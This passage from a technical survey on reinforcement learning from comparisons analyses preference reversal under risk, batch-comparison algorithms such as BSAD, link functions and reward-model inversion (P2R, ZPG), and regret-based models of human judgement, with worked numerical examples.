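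| Learner | Races ending in elimination | Average completion time | Win rate of the dominance learner against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic dominance | 41% | 5.29 | – |
| Reward, penalty 10 | 48% | 4.34 | 50.5% |
| Reward, penalty 25 | 31% | 7.14 | 57% |
| Reward, penalty 40 | 26% | 9.09 | 60% |

The dominance learner needed no penalty, whereas the reward learners' driving depended heavily on which penalty they were given. But the dominance learner did only negligibly better than the reward learner with the smallest penalty, so a well-chosen reward can work almost as well.

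Finding the best plan under such criteria can be hard. Gilbert and Spanjaard look for the plan whose worst defeat is mildest. For the general family of criteria, they prove that this problem is NP-hard if the agent must use a deterministic plan, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the tree. If the agent can use randomised plans, linear programming solves the problem in polynomial time.

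*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) avoids cycles by using Borda scores. An option's Borda score is its probability of beating an opponent drawn uniformly from all the options, which is defined for any pattern of preferences. In the paper's model, the learner compares two options in each state it visits, and the pair it picks can affect the next state. The loss at each step depends on the two Borda scores, and losses add over the steps, so values are defined as they are with ordinary rewards. The learner therefore optimises success against a random opponent in each state, which need not agree with an underlying reward.

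On the stake-growing chain, these rules disagree with one another and with expected return. Of the five plans, plan 2 has the highest Borda score, at 54%. Plan 3 has the narrowest worst defeat, losing to plan 4 in 55.4% of comparisons. Expected return selects plan 4, and backward induction by comparisons selects plan 0.

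## Comparing batches of outcomes instead of single ones

All of these rules except expected return start from comparisons between single outcomes. Zhang and colleagues keep the majority rule, but their judge looks at M trajectories from each action and picks the set with the higher average return. With M = 1, this is an ordinary outcome comparison. As M grows, each set's average approaches the action value, so the judge compares roughly the same two numbers that backward induction would compare.

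In the four-step stake-growing chain, plan 4, which continues to the end, becomes the majority-preferred plan once the judge sees just two independent runs of each plan. It then wins 65% of comparisons with plan 0, 66% with plan 1, 67% with plan 2 and 57% with plan 3. Longer chains need larger batches. Over 20 steps, the judge must see 60 runs of each plan before continuing to the end beats stopping immediately.

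### Batch size in the running example

With D = 10, a lucky draw of action 1 returns 9 more than action 2, and every other draw returns ε less. If K of the M draws are lucky, action 1's batch has the higher average when

9K > ε(M − K)

One lucky draw therefore makes up for 90 ordinary draws when ε = 0.1, but for only 10 when ε = 0.9.

With ε = 0.1, one lucky draw is enough to win any batch of up to 90 outcomes, so action 1's win rate is the chance of at least one lucky draw, 1 − 0.9ᴹ. This rate first exceeds one half at M = 7. With ε = 0.9, the same formula holds up to M = 10. At M = 11, one lucky draw produces only a tie, and at M = 12 action 1 needs two lucky draws to win.

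| Batch size M | Win rate of action 1, ε = 0.1 | Win rate of action 1, ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 34% | 34% |
| 7 | 52% | 52% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% |
| 12 | 72% | 34% |
| 21 | 89% | 64% |
| 23 | 91% | 41% |
| 56 | 99.7% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 55% |

In the last column, the win rate climbs while the required number of lucky draws stays the same and drops whenever that number goes up by one. The drops get smaller as M grows, and from M = 57 onwards the win rate stays above one half and rises slowly. Action 1 reaches a 90% win rate at M = 22 when ε = 0.1, but only at about M = 1,800 when ε = 0.9.

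This makes it hard to find a safe batch size by trial. With ε = 0.9, a developer who increased M from 10 to 12 would see the majority switch to the worse action, and might reasonably but wrongly trust the larger batch.

Whatever the value of ε, a batch needs at least seven draws, because action 1 always loses when its batch contains no lucky draw. With ε = 0.1, the smallest sufficient batch grows roughly in proportion to D, to 69 when D = 100 and 693 when D = 1,000. Batches also correct the preference in Yu's mirror case, in which an action usually returns 1 and occasionally returns −20. A single −20 outweighs up to 19 gains, so with batches of seven, the safe action wins whenever the risky action's batch contains at least one −20, which is again 52% of the time.

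### Lemma 1: a batch size that always suffices

Zhang and colleagues prove that large enough batches remove the reversal in general. Suppose all returns lie between 0 and D, and let Δ be the smallest gap in action value between the best action and any other action in the same state. By their Lemma 1, the best action is majority-preferred in every state if the batch size M is at least on the order of D²/Δ².

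The proof pairs the trajectories in the two batches. Each pair has a difference in return between −D and D, with an average of at least Δ. For the better action to lose, the mean of M such differences must fall below zero, which is at least Δ below its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the mean of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, gives

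P(the better action's batch loses) ≤ exp(−MΔ² / 2D²)

At M = 8D²/Δ², the right-hand side is e⁻⁴, or about 2%, which is far below the one half that the lemma requires.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the running example, it requires 1,220 trajectories per action when ε = 0.1, although 7 are enough, and almost 99,000 when ε = 0.9, although 57 are enough. Part of the excess comes from the constant, since setting the bound to one half instead of 2% reduces the two figures to 212 and about 17,100. The rest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the returns and so must also hold for cases with far more spread than this one.

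A bound that uses the spread is much closer. The median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean. If σ is the standard deviation of the difference between two single returns, the difference between two batch averages has mean Δ and standard deviation σ/√M. Its median must therefore be positive once σ/√M is below Δ, or

M > σ² / Δ²

A positive median means that the better action wins most comparisons. The condition gives M = 12 for ε = 0.1 and about 1,090 for ε = 0.9. The batch must be so much larger for ε = 0.9 because the advantage is nine times smaller and its square appears in the denominator, while the spread is nearly the same.

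These results assume a judge who always picks the set with the higher average return. Most other work assumes a logistic judge, whose probability of preferring a set rises smoothly with its lead in average return. Zhang and colleagues print the logistic formula with the exponent's sign reversed, as 1/(1 + exp(x)), where x is the first set's lead. Under that formula, a set that leads by 0.81 would win only 31% of the time. The correct formula, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), gives 69%. The error doesn't affect their results, which don't use the formula.

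### How BSAD learns from batches

Zhang and colleagues use batch comparisons in their backward learning algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD). Once BSAD has fixed the actions for all later steps, it learns step h as follows.

1. The agent first has to reach the states at step h. It uses an exploration rule that needs no rewards and favours states it has seldom visited, so that even hard-to-reach states get enough visits.
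2. In each state at step h, the algorithm picks a candidate at random from the actions that could still, given the uncertainty in the record so far, win at least half of their comparisons with every other action. The agent takes this action on M visits and follows the fixed policy afterwards.
3. The algorithm then picks a challenger, the action with the highest plausible win rate against the candidate. The agent takes it on the next M visits, again following the fixed policy afterwards.
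4. The judge compares the two batches, looking only at the part of each trajectory from step h onwards. The algorithm adds the result to the record for that pair of actions.
5. The duels continue until, in every state at step h, one action's estimated win rate against each alternative is at least one half even after subtracting a margin for uncertainty. The algorithm fixes those actions and moves back to step h − 1.

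The margin shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of duels. If M is large enough to make the best action the majority-preferred one in every state, BSAD returns the optimal policy with high probability. Call the amount by which an action's win rate exceeds one half its probability gap. With S states, A actions and an allowed failure probability of order δ, the number of episodes is at most of the order of the sum over steps h of

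S · A³ · h² · M · log(1/δ) / (probability gap × reach probability)²

apart from further logarithmic factors. The reach probability is the highest chance that any policy has of getting to a given state, and the state and action for which the product is smallest set the bound.

In this bound, a larger batch size M requires more outcomes per duel, but it tends to widen the probability gap, which reduces the number of duels needed. For the running example with ε = 0.1, M divided by the squared gap is about 14,900 at M = 7, where the win rate is barely above one half. It falls to 437 at M = 10 and to a minimum of 136 at M = 24, then rises to about 400 at M = 100.

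When M is of the order given by Lemma 1, the bound depends on D²/Δ² instead of the probability gap. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons is almost no harder than learning from rewards, except for extra factors in the numbers of actions and steps. This conclusion assumes a suitable M, and choosing one with Lemma 1 requires knowing Δ, which is unknown at the start because the algorithm never receives a reward. The stopping rule does not detect when M is too small, because it checks whether an action reliably wins its duels, and action 2 does so with M = 4.

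### The simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested BSAD on the two-step example with D = 10, using two copies of the start state that occur with different probabilities and averaging the results over 100 runs. With M = 2 and M = 4, BSAD settled on the worse policy. With larger batches it found the optimal one, and the number of episodes it needed fell and then rose as M increased, as the bound predicts. The paper does not give the value of ε, but for every permitted value, action 1 wins only 19% of comparisons at M = 2 and 34% at M = 4, which explains both failures.

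BSAD outperformed a batched version of PEPS, Xu and colleagues' method, at every exploration length tested. The batched version explores for a fixed number of episodes instead of stopping when the answer is clear. BSAD also outperformed P2R and REGIME, which first infer rewards from the comparisons, and it took 171 milliseconds of computing time, against 5,898 for P2R and 4,614 for REGIME. It did almost as well as ordinary Q-learning, which learns from the rewards directly.

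This test favours batches because it has only one real decision to learn and because the judge is a program that averages without error at any batch size.

### Can people average many outcomes?

Zhang and colleagues argue that judging batches should not be fundamentally harder than judging single trajectories if the batches are not too large. In their example, an evaluator reads several responses from each of two language models and decides which model is better on average. They did not test this with people, but psychologists have studied how well people average simpler things.

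The most encouraging evidence comes from a study of how people average numbers. In *Adaptive Spontaneous Transitions between Two Mechanisms of Numerical Averaging*, Brezis, Bronfman and Usher (2015) showed people 4, 8 or 16 two-digit numbers at two per second and asked for the average. The estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with the true averages, and the typical error was about as large for 16 numbers (7.5) as for 4 (7.4). In one experiment with skewed sets, where the mean and median differ, the estimates of all 18 participants were closer to the mean than to the median, as batch comparison requires. But the errors are substantial. An error of 7.5 on a two-digit scale corresponds to about 0.8 in the running example, which is roughly action 1's entire advantage when ε = 0.1.

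Visual experiments give less reason to expect that people will judge a batch by its true mean. Iakovlev and Utochkin (2023), in *Ensemble averaging*, showed observers 24 small triangles for half a second and asked for their average orientation. In all four experiments, when the set was skewed, the answers shifted from the true mean towards the most common orientation. *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations* describes earlier findings in which people gave less weight to unusual colours, shapes and facial expressions. Action 1's unusual outcome is the lucky draw, and its most common outcome is worse than action 2, so similar biases could still lead people to prefer action 2.

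Larger batches do not correct this kind of bias. Suppose the judge gives each lucky draw a weight of w and each ordinary draw a weight of 1. In a large batch, lucky draws add an average of 0.1 × 9 × w per draw to action 1's weighted total and ordinary draws subtract 0.9 × ε, so action 1 wins only if w is greater than ε. With ε = 0.1, the judge could discount lucky draws by almost 90% and still choose correctly. With ε = 0.9, a discount of just over 10% makes action 1 lose, and larger batches make it lose more reliably.

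*Robust averaging of emotional faces and its association with psychotic-like experiences* suggests how large the discount might be. In people's judgements, faces near the extremes of a set had an average weight of 0.20, about 0.45 times the 0.44 for faces near the middle. This difference appeared only in sets that varied widely. If the same ratio applied to returns, large batches would correct the reversal at ε = 0.1 but not at ε = 0.9. It is far from clear that it would apply, because half of the faces in each set counted as extreme, whereas a lucky draw is one outcome in ten. People might also give extra attention to a return ten times the usual size instead of discounting it.

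People may also use only some of the outcomes they see. Iakovlev and Utochkin report that many models explain human accuracy by assuming that observers average only about the square root of the number of items shown. People shown a batch of 49 outcomes would then average about 7 of them, and 7 is the smallest batch size that works in the running example. Comparing batches also requires tracking two averages at once. Utochkin and Vostrikov (2017), in *The numerosity and mean size of multiple objects are perceived independently*, found that people did somewhat worse when they had to track the mean sizes of two separate sets.

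Judging how good something is may differ from judging its size or angle. *The pleasure of multiple images* cites an experiment in which people rated the combined pleasure of two images as the average of their separate pleasures, but each batch had only two images. A judge might also choose a batch for a property that no single outcome has, such as variety, rather than for its average return. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) compares groups to capture such properties. For example, 3 and 5 are equally good answers when a model is asked for a random digit, but many answers together show whether it favours one digit.

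Larger batches also take more work to judge. Even with clips as short as those Christiano and colleagues used, one comparison at M = 57 would take two to four minutes to watch, and long written responses would take far longer to read. People could instead score each outcome separately and let a computer average the scores, but comparisons were meant to replace numerical scores.

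## Noisy comparisons and what a learned reward model recovers

Comparisons can show how much better one outcome is than another if judges sometimes make mistakes. The difference is probably large if judges nearly always prefer one outcome, and small if their answers split 55 to 45. Methods that learn rewards from comparisons rely on this relation. Mistakes also change the win rates, because judges make more of them when two returns are close.

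### The link function

A judge who compares trajectories with returns x and y prefers the first with probability σ(x − y), where the link function σ is increasing and equals one half at zero. Most models also assume σ(y − x) = 1 − σ(x − y), so the order in which the judge sees the trajectories does not affect the probabilities.

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out three links. Under the noiseless link, the higher return always wins. The logistic link is

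σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/c))

where the temperature c sets how noisy the judge is. The linear link is ½ + kx, which makes sense only for differences small enough to keep the result between 0 and 1.

The logistic link gives the Bradley–Terry model. At temperature 1, which applies below unless stated otherwise, an option with a lead of 1 wins 73% of comparisons, a lead of 3 wins 95%, and a lead of 9 wins 99.99%. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, explain such links by treating each person's liking for an option as a value that everyone shares plus a private random term. The person picks the option with the larger total. The link is logistic if the private terms follow a Gumbel distribution. A normal distribution gives the probit model, whose link is the cumulative normal curve.

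When chance affects the returns, the win rate of an action is the average of the link over all possible pairs of outcomes. If the two actions have random returns X and Y, the win rate is E[σ(X − Y)]. In the running example with D = 10, action 1 leads by 9 with probability 0.1 and trails by ε otherwise, so its win rate is

0.1 · σ(9) + 0.9 · σ(−ε)

At ε = 0.1, the win rate is 0.1 × 0.9999 + 0.9 × 0.475, or about 53%, close to the 55% for a judge who cannot tell 0.9 from 1 at all. At ε = 0.9, the judge still notices most of the losses, and the win rate rises from 10% to only 36%.

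### How much noise removes a reversal

The condition for reversal against a sure alternative extends to noisy judges. Let the risky action gain g with probability p and lose l otherwise, and write s(x) = σ(x) − ½ for the amount by which a lead of x lifts the chance of winning above one half. The win rate is then ½ + p · s(g) − (1 − p) · s(l). The risky action is better on average but loses most comparisons when

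s(g) / s(l) < (1 − p) / p < g / l

With a noiseless judge, s is ½ for every lead, so the left-hand side is 1 and the condition is unchanged. With a linear link, s(g)/s(l) equals g/l, so no odds can lie between them and reversal is impossible. The logistic link flattens out as the difference grows, so it falls between these two cases. At ε = 0.1, the gain is 90 times the loss but counts for only 20 times as much in the comparisons. That is still more than the odds of 9, so the reversal disappears. At ε = 0.9, the gain is 10 times the loss but counts for only 2.4 times as much, and the reversal remains. It also remains in Yu's rare-disaster example, where the safe action's win rate rises from 10% to 34%.

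The temperature determines how close the logistic judge is to each extreme.

| Temperature c | Win rate of action 1, ε = 0.1 | Win rate of action 1, ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (noiseless) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 10% |
| 1 | 53% | 36% |
| 5 | 53% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 52% | 50.1% |
| 100 | 50.2% | 50.02% |

As c approaches zero, the link becomes a step, and only the sign of each difference counts. As c grows, every difference becomes small relative to c, and the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, with slope 1/(4c). The win rate is then approximately

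E[½ + (X − Y)/(4c)] = ½ + Δ/(4c)

where Δ is the difference in action value. Very noisy judges therefore favour the action with the higher mean, but only just. At ε = 0.9, action 1 wins a majority once the temperature exceeds about 7.7, when the judge prefers a return of 10 to a return of 1 only 76% of the time. Its win rate never exceeds 50.2% at any temperature, and confirming so small a majority would take hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

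A linear judge also favours the higher mean, but need not be as noisy about large differences. The steepest linear link that gives valid probabilities for differences up to 9 has k = 1/18, and it gives action 1 win rates of 54.5% and 50.5%. This judge always prefers 10 to 1 but prefers 1 to 0.1 only 55% of the time, a pattern few people would show.

More accurate judgements can bring the reversal back. Suppose several logistic judges compare the same pair of outcomes and the majority decides. At ε = 0.1, action 1's win rate falls to 49.5% with a panel of nine and to 38% with a panel of 101. As the panel grows, the win rate approaches 10%, because the majority verdict approaches that of a noiseless judge.

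### Two ways of using the same comparisons

A learner can use a set of comparisons as votes between actions, as BSAD and PPS do, and keep the action that wins most of them. It can also work out the difference in return behind each comparison frequency and then average these differences over chance. For the logistic link at temperature 1, the inverse of the link is

σ⁻¹(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the running example with ε = 0.9, the two procedures give opposite answers.

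| Outcome of action 1, compared with action 2's return of 1 | How often it occurs | How often judges prefer it | Difference in return, from the inverse link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of 10 | 10% | 99.99% | +9 |
| Return of 0.1 | 90% | 28.9% | −0.9 |
| Average | | 36% | +0.09 |

The vote selects action 2 and the average difference selects action 1, although both use the same judges' answers. They differ only in whether the learner averages before or after inverting the link function. Averaging first loses the information that one kind of win was almost unanimous.

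Fitting a reward model is the usual way to apply the inverse link. Training chooses the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means minimising

−Σ ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

over all comparisons. With enough data, the fitted scores match the true returns, up to a constant that is the same for every trajectory and so doesn't affect any decision. The learner then finds the best policy for those scores by ordinary methods such as backward induction.

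This works only if the reward model's input includes which outcome occurred. A model that scored only the choice of action would be fitted to a single win rate, 36% for action 1. It would score action 1 below action 2 by ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.57, and so rank the actions in the same wrong order as the vote.

### The Preference-to-Reward interface

Wang and colleagues turn the second procedure into a general method, the Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R), which lets an ordinary reward-learning algorithm run on comparisons. P2R starts with a set of candidate reward functions and one fixed reference trajectory, collected with a random policy. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, P2R does the following.

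1. It checks whether the remaining candidates roughly agree on how much better or worse the new trajectory is than the reference. If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
2. If they disagree, judges compare the new trajectory with the reference m times. P2R applies the inverse link to the share of wins and returns the result as the reward.
3. It then discards the candidates that fit the measured differences too poorly.

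If the learning algorithm tolerates small errors in the rewards, it needs no more runs in the environment than it would with the true rewards. The number of comparisons depends mainly on how complicated the reward function may be, not on the number of runs. With S states, A actions, H steps and a tolerated shortfall of η in value, P2R needs on the order of H²S²A²/(α²η²) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible differences in return.

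The slope matters because P2R inverts the link, so where the link is nearly flat, a small error in the measured frequency becomes a large error in the return. Wang and colleagues note that for the logistic link α can shrink exponentially as H grows. If returns lie between 0 and 10, α is about 0.000045 and 1/α² is nearly 500 million. This guarantee covers the worst case, and the running example needs far fewer comparisons, though still a great many.

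### What comparisons leave undetermined

P2R assumes that the link is known and has a positive slope everywhere. Wang and colleagues prove that neither assumption can simply be dropped. In their Lemma 3, a noiseless judge always prefers final state s₁ to s₂ and s₂ to s₃. Action a leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability, and action b leads to s₂. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 for s₁, s₂ and s₃ fit these comparisons and make action a better than b by 0.25 in expectation. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit them equally well but make b better by 0.25.

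The same thing happened in the running example at ε = 0.1, where lowering the rare reward from 10 to 1.5 made action 2 better without changing any comparison. At ε = 0.9, lowering the rare reward to 9 is enough, because action 1's value falls from 1.09 to 0.99.

Fitting a reward model to such answers does not solve the problem. Suppose a noiseless judge compares outcomes of action 1 with outcomes of action 2, and a developer fits the Bradley–Terry model with scores restricted to between 0 and 10. The best fit gives the top outcome a score of 10, the middle one about 6.1 and the bottom one 0. Action 1 then has an average score of 1 and action 2 has about 6.1. These scores depend on the permitted range and the number of comparisons of each kind, not on the true returns, so selecting the action with the higher average score would favor action 2 by a wide margin at either value of ε.

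Lemma 2 concerns a noisy judge whose link is unknown. Judges prefer s₁ to s₂ 70% of the time, s₂ to s₃ 80% of the time, and s₁ to s₃ 90.3% of the time. A logistic link explains all three frequencies with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A link made of straight segments, steep near zero and flatter beyond 0.3, explains them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Action b again leads to s₂. If action a leads to s₁ with probability 0.61 and to s₃ otherwise, b is better under the logistic link and a is better under the other. (Wang and colleagues print the two probabilities the other way round, which would make b better under both links. Exchanging them restores the result.)

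The disagreement in Lemma 2 occurs only if action a leads to s₁ with a probability between 0.60 and about 0.62, because the two links imply similar ratios between the gain and the loss. Links differ more when the gaps are very large. Suppose the judges in the running example follow the logistic model but a developer assumes the probit model. On the probit scale, the developer would read the 99.99% as a lead of 3.67 and the 28.9% as a deficit of 0.56. The lead is then only 6.6 times the deficit, which is less than the odds of 9 at ε = 0.9, so the developer would choose action 2.

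In principle, the data could expose this mistake, because the probit model implies that a return of 0.1 beats a return of 10 about once in 80,000 comparisons, while logistic judges prefer the smaller return about once in 20,000. But no ordinary data set has enough comparisons of this pair to show the difference. Zhang and Ying remark that the Bradley–Terry and probit models are often most accurate when the options are close in value, but the rare branch and its alternative are far apart.

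### The cost of measuring a large gap

Even with a known link, measuring a large gap takes many comparisons, because its size can be estimated only from how rarely the better outcome loses. A gap of 9 produces one loss in about 8,100 comparisons. At ε = 0.9, the two actions are equally good if the gap is 8.1, which produces one loss in about 3,300. Distinguishing these two rates with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 68,000 comparisons of the rare outcome with action 2's outcome. If judges could state the gap as a number, with a typical error of 1, about 14 answers would be enough.

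At ε = 0.1, the same rare outcome causes no difficulty. The actions are now equally good if the gap is 0.9, and judges would then prefer the worse outcome 29% of the time. The better outcome would win ten comparisons in a row only 3% of the time, so ten straight wins make a gap that small unlikely. The learner still can't tell whether the gap is 5 or 9, but both values favour action 1. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on both the size of the gap and how precisely the learner must know it to choose the better action.

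The choice of reference trajectory in P2R also matters. If it had the return of 10, both other outcomes would lose almost every comparison with it, winning once in 8,100 and once in 20,000, and the learner would struggle to measure even the small difference between them. Intermediate outcomes make a large gap easier to measure, but the running example has none. With outcomes worth 3.25, 5.5 and 7.75, a learner could measure the gap of 9 as four steps of 2.25 and reach the same precision with roughly one-fortieth as many comparisons.

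Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use a similar idea to train language models. They trace the problem to the same flat part of the link. The error in an estimated reward is roughly the error in the preference probability divided by the link's slope. As a result, guarantees for earlier methods that collect comparisons during training worsen exponentially with the range of rewards, R_max. Many of those methods compare the current model's responses with those of a fixed reference model. Once the current model is much better, it wins almost every time, so the comparisons provide little information about how to improve it further.

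Their algorithm, SE-POPO, divides training into intervals. A fixed model supplies the opposing responses in each interval, and the model trained by the end of that interval supplies them in the next. The algorithm also explores responses that might plausibly have a high win rate against the opponent, rather than a high reward. The proof shows that if a response's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, its reward falls short of the best response's by at most 20 R_max times its shortfall in win probability. The total number of comparisons then grows only polynomially with R_max. Earlier researchers had conjectured that exponential growth might be unavoidable.

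This result doesn't extend to the running example. SE-POPO looks for the best response to each prompt, and no chance event follows the response, so ranking the responses correctly is enough. In the running example, the learner must also know the size of the gap to weigh the rare branch against the common one. With D = 20 and ε = 0.9, the actions are equally good when the gap is 17.1, and a gap that size produces about one loss in 27 million comparisons. Every comparison that involves the rare outcome is about this lopsided or more so, and changing the opponent can't help because there are no outcomes in between. Any algorithm therefore needs exponentially many comparisons for this process.

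Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that the number of samples needed to fit a Bradley–Terry reward model grows exponentially with the largest reward. They suggest measuring a reward model's quality by how often it ranks pairs of responses differently from the true reward, and prove that a small error of this kind does not guarantee a small loss in expected reward. For example, lowering the rare reward from 10 to 9 at ε = 0.9 keeps the ranking of every pair of outcomes but changes which action is better. A developer who tested a reward model only by its accuracy on held-out comparisons would therefore miss this fault.

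*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that receive a noisy numerical reward for each action. One learner fits the rewards, and another fits the differences between pairs of rewards. For both, the bounds on squared error grow only polynomially with the largest reward. The difficulty with large rewards therefore comes from replacing each numerical difference with a single answer that is almost always the same, not from working with pairs.

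### From comparison frequencies to value differences

Zhang and Ying use the inverse link without fitting a reward model. Their zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG) adjusts a policy that has d numerical parameters, and each update has five steps.

1. The algorithm shifts the parameters by a small distance μ in a random direction v, which gives a slightly different policy.
2. It runs the current policy and the shifted policy N times each and pairs up the trajectories.
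3. For each pair, M judges say which trajectory is better. The algorithm records the share who prefer the one from the shifted policy, and trims shares very close to 0 or 1, where the inverse link would be infinite.
4. It applies the inverse link to each share and averages the results over the N pairs. The average estimates how much more valuable the shifted policy is.
5. It multiplies this estimate by d/μ and moves the parameters by a proportional amount along v, or the opposite way if the estimate is negative.

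In symbols, with pₙ for the trimmed share in pair n, the fourth step is

V(shifted) − V(current) ≈ (1/N) · Σ σ⁻¹(pₙ)

The algorithm avoids reversal by applying the inverse link before averaging. Suppose the current policy in the running example takes action 1 half of the time and the shifted policy takes it 60% of the time, with ε = 0.9. The shifted policy's expected reward is higher by 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, and with enough judges the estimate approaches this difference. The shifted policy would win only 48.6% of comparisons, so if the algorithm counted votes instead, the update would move away from action 1.

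The number of judges per pair limits this accuracy. With 1,000 judges and a gap of 9, there is an 88% chance that nobody prefers the worse outcome. The trimming rule then sets the estimate to the largest possible gap, which is 10 if returns can range from 0 to 10. The average estimate is about 9.6 for a true gap of 9 and 9.2 for a true gap of 8.1, so the algorithm would favour action 1 even when the two actions are equally good. Removing this bias requires more judges per pair rather than more pairs. Zhang and Ying prove that ZPG approaches a policy that no small change improves, at a rate that includes separate error terms for M and N. They treat the steepness of the inverse link as a constant in this rate, but for logistic judges it grows exponentially with the range of returns.

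The test of ZPG used a 5 × 5 grid with random rewards, where each move went in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. Each update used a million judgements, from 1,000 simulated judges on each of 1,000 pairs. With logistic judges, ZPG reached an average return of 1.94, against 1.80 for a reward model followed by standard reinforcement learning. Both figures have a stated margin of 0.09, so their ranges overlap slightly. Direct Preference Optimization, which fits the policy to the comparisons with a formula that assumes deterministic transitions, reached −4.13, and a version that collects new comparisons during training reached 1.71. When the judges followed a different link, the reward-model method still assumed the logistic one, and its return fell only to 1.72. This suggests that a wrong link often does little harm, though the grid was not designed to make the decision depend on a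 rare, very large return.

In later work, Zhang and Ying (2025) drop the assumption that the link is known. Their algorithm, *Sign-SZPO*, therefore cannot invert the link and returns to voting. Judges compare batches of trajectories from the current and the shifted policy, and the algorithm moves the parameters towards whichever policy wins more comparisons. By Lemma 2, no such method can always find the best policy from single outcomes, so the guarantee for Sign-SZPO includes an error term that depends on the smallest difference in value that the votes can reliably detect at a given batch size. That difference is at most of the order of the largest return divided by the square root of the batch size, up to logarithmic factors. More votes and more updates shrink the other error terms but not this one, which only larger batches are sure to reduce.

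## Judging a decision by its outcome or by its prospects

Larger batches help because they show the judge more of what an action can lead to. A judge who already knows the odds needs them less. If the forecast gave a 5% chance of rain, a person can think it was sensible to leave the umbrella at home even though it rained. Similarly, a judge could watch an unlucky run of action 1 and still think the agent chose well. Whether comparisons favour the reward-optimal action therefore depends on what people evaluate when they compare two runs.

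### Four ways to score a segment

Judges often see only a segment, a stretch of a trajectory that may stop before the end. As before, V and Q are the values of states and actions under optimal later choices. Researchers have proposed four scores that might decide which of two segments a judge prefers:

Partial return = Σ rₜ

Regret = Σ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

Change in expected return = Σ rₜ + V(last state) − V(first state)

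Bootstrapped return = Σ rₜ + V̂(last state)

Partial return is the reward collected within the segment, and most methods that learn from comparisons assume that judges use it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret instead, which adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available. A segment of only optimal actions has zero regret. The other two scores add expected future reward to the reward collected so far. In the bootstrapped return, V̂ is the judge's own estimate of that future reward, which may be wrong.

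If nothing is random, regret is the change in expected return with its sign reversed, because each Q(sₜ, aₜ) equals the reward at that step plus the value of the next state, and the intermediate values cancel in the sum. If the next state is random, the two can differ, because Q averages over all the states that could have come next, while the change in expected return uses the one that did.

### An unlucky run of action 1

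In the running example with ε = 0.1, the start state has a value of 1.81. The table scores complete runs.

| Run | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1, rare branch | 10 | +8.19 | 0 |
| Action 1, common branch | 0.9 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.81 |

A judge who goes by partial return prefers action 2 to the unlucky run, because action 2 returns 1 and the unlucky run returns 0.9. A judge who goes by regret prefers the unlucky run, because action 1 was the best choice at the start and no later choice was a mistake. If this judge makes no errors, action 1 wins every comparison. If the judge's choices instead follow a logistic function of regret, the judge would prefer action 1 in 69% of comparisons at ε = 0.1 and 52% at ε = 0.9, whichever branch came up.

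For complete runs, the change in expected return gives the same ranking as partial return, because nothing remains to be earned at the end and both runs begin in the same state. Looking ahead from the end of a run therefore doesn't remove the reversal. Looking ahead does help if the segment stops before the chance event is resolved. For example, the courier's mountain pass is open one day in four and pays 80. If the segment ends as the courier turns towards the pass, with the weather there still unknown, a judge who looks ahead compares an expected 20 with the road's 5. If the segment continues to the closed pass, the same judge compares 0 with 5.

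*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses comparisons of whole trajectories to reduce the harm from assuming the wrong model of judgement. Comparing whole trajectories makes the first and third scores agree, but regret still differs from both when outcomes depend on chance.

When an error-free judge compares runs by regret, an optimal policy never loses, because its regret is zero and no run can score below zero. In the four-step stake-growing chain, plan 4 has a win rate of 100% against plan 0 and at least 75% against each of the others, so the cycle among the five plans no longer prevents a winner.

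Comparing regret can still favor the worse of two inferior plans. Plan 0, which stops at once, forgoes 2.07 − 1 = 1.07. Under plan 1, the agent correctly continues once and, if the stake survives, stops with 1.5 when the position is worth 2.59, which forgoes 1.09. Plan 1 therefore has slightly more regret than plan 0 in 80% of runs. In the other 20%, it has none because the stake is lost before the agent can make its mistake. Plan 0 wins 80% of comparisons, although plan 1 has the higher expected return. Regret removes the effect of luck after an action, but luck still affects which mistakes the agent has a chance to make.

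### What each kind of judgement can reveal

Knox and colleagues call a model of judgement identifiable if, given unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments of a given length, any reward function that fits the comparisons as well as possible has the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that regret is identifiable, whether or not the judge makes errors. Only segments made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret, the lowest possible, so the top-ranked segments contain exactly the optimal actions.

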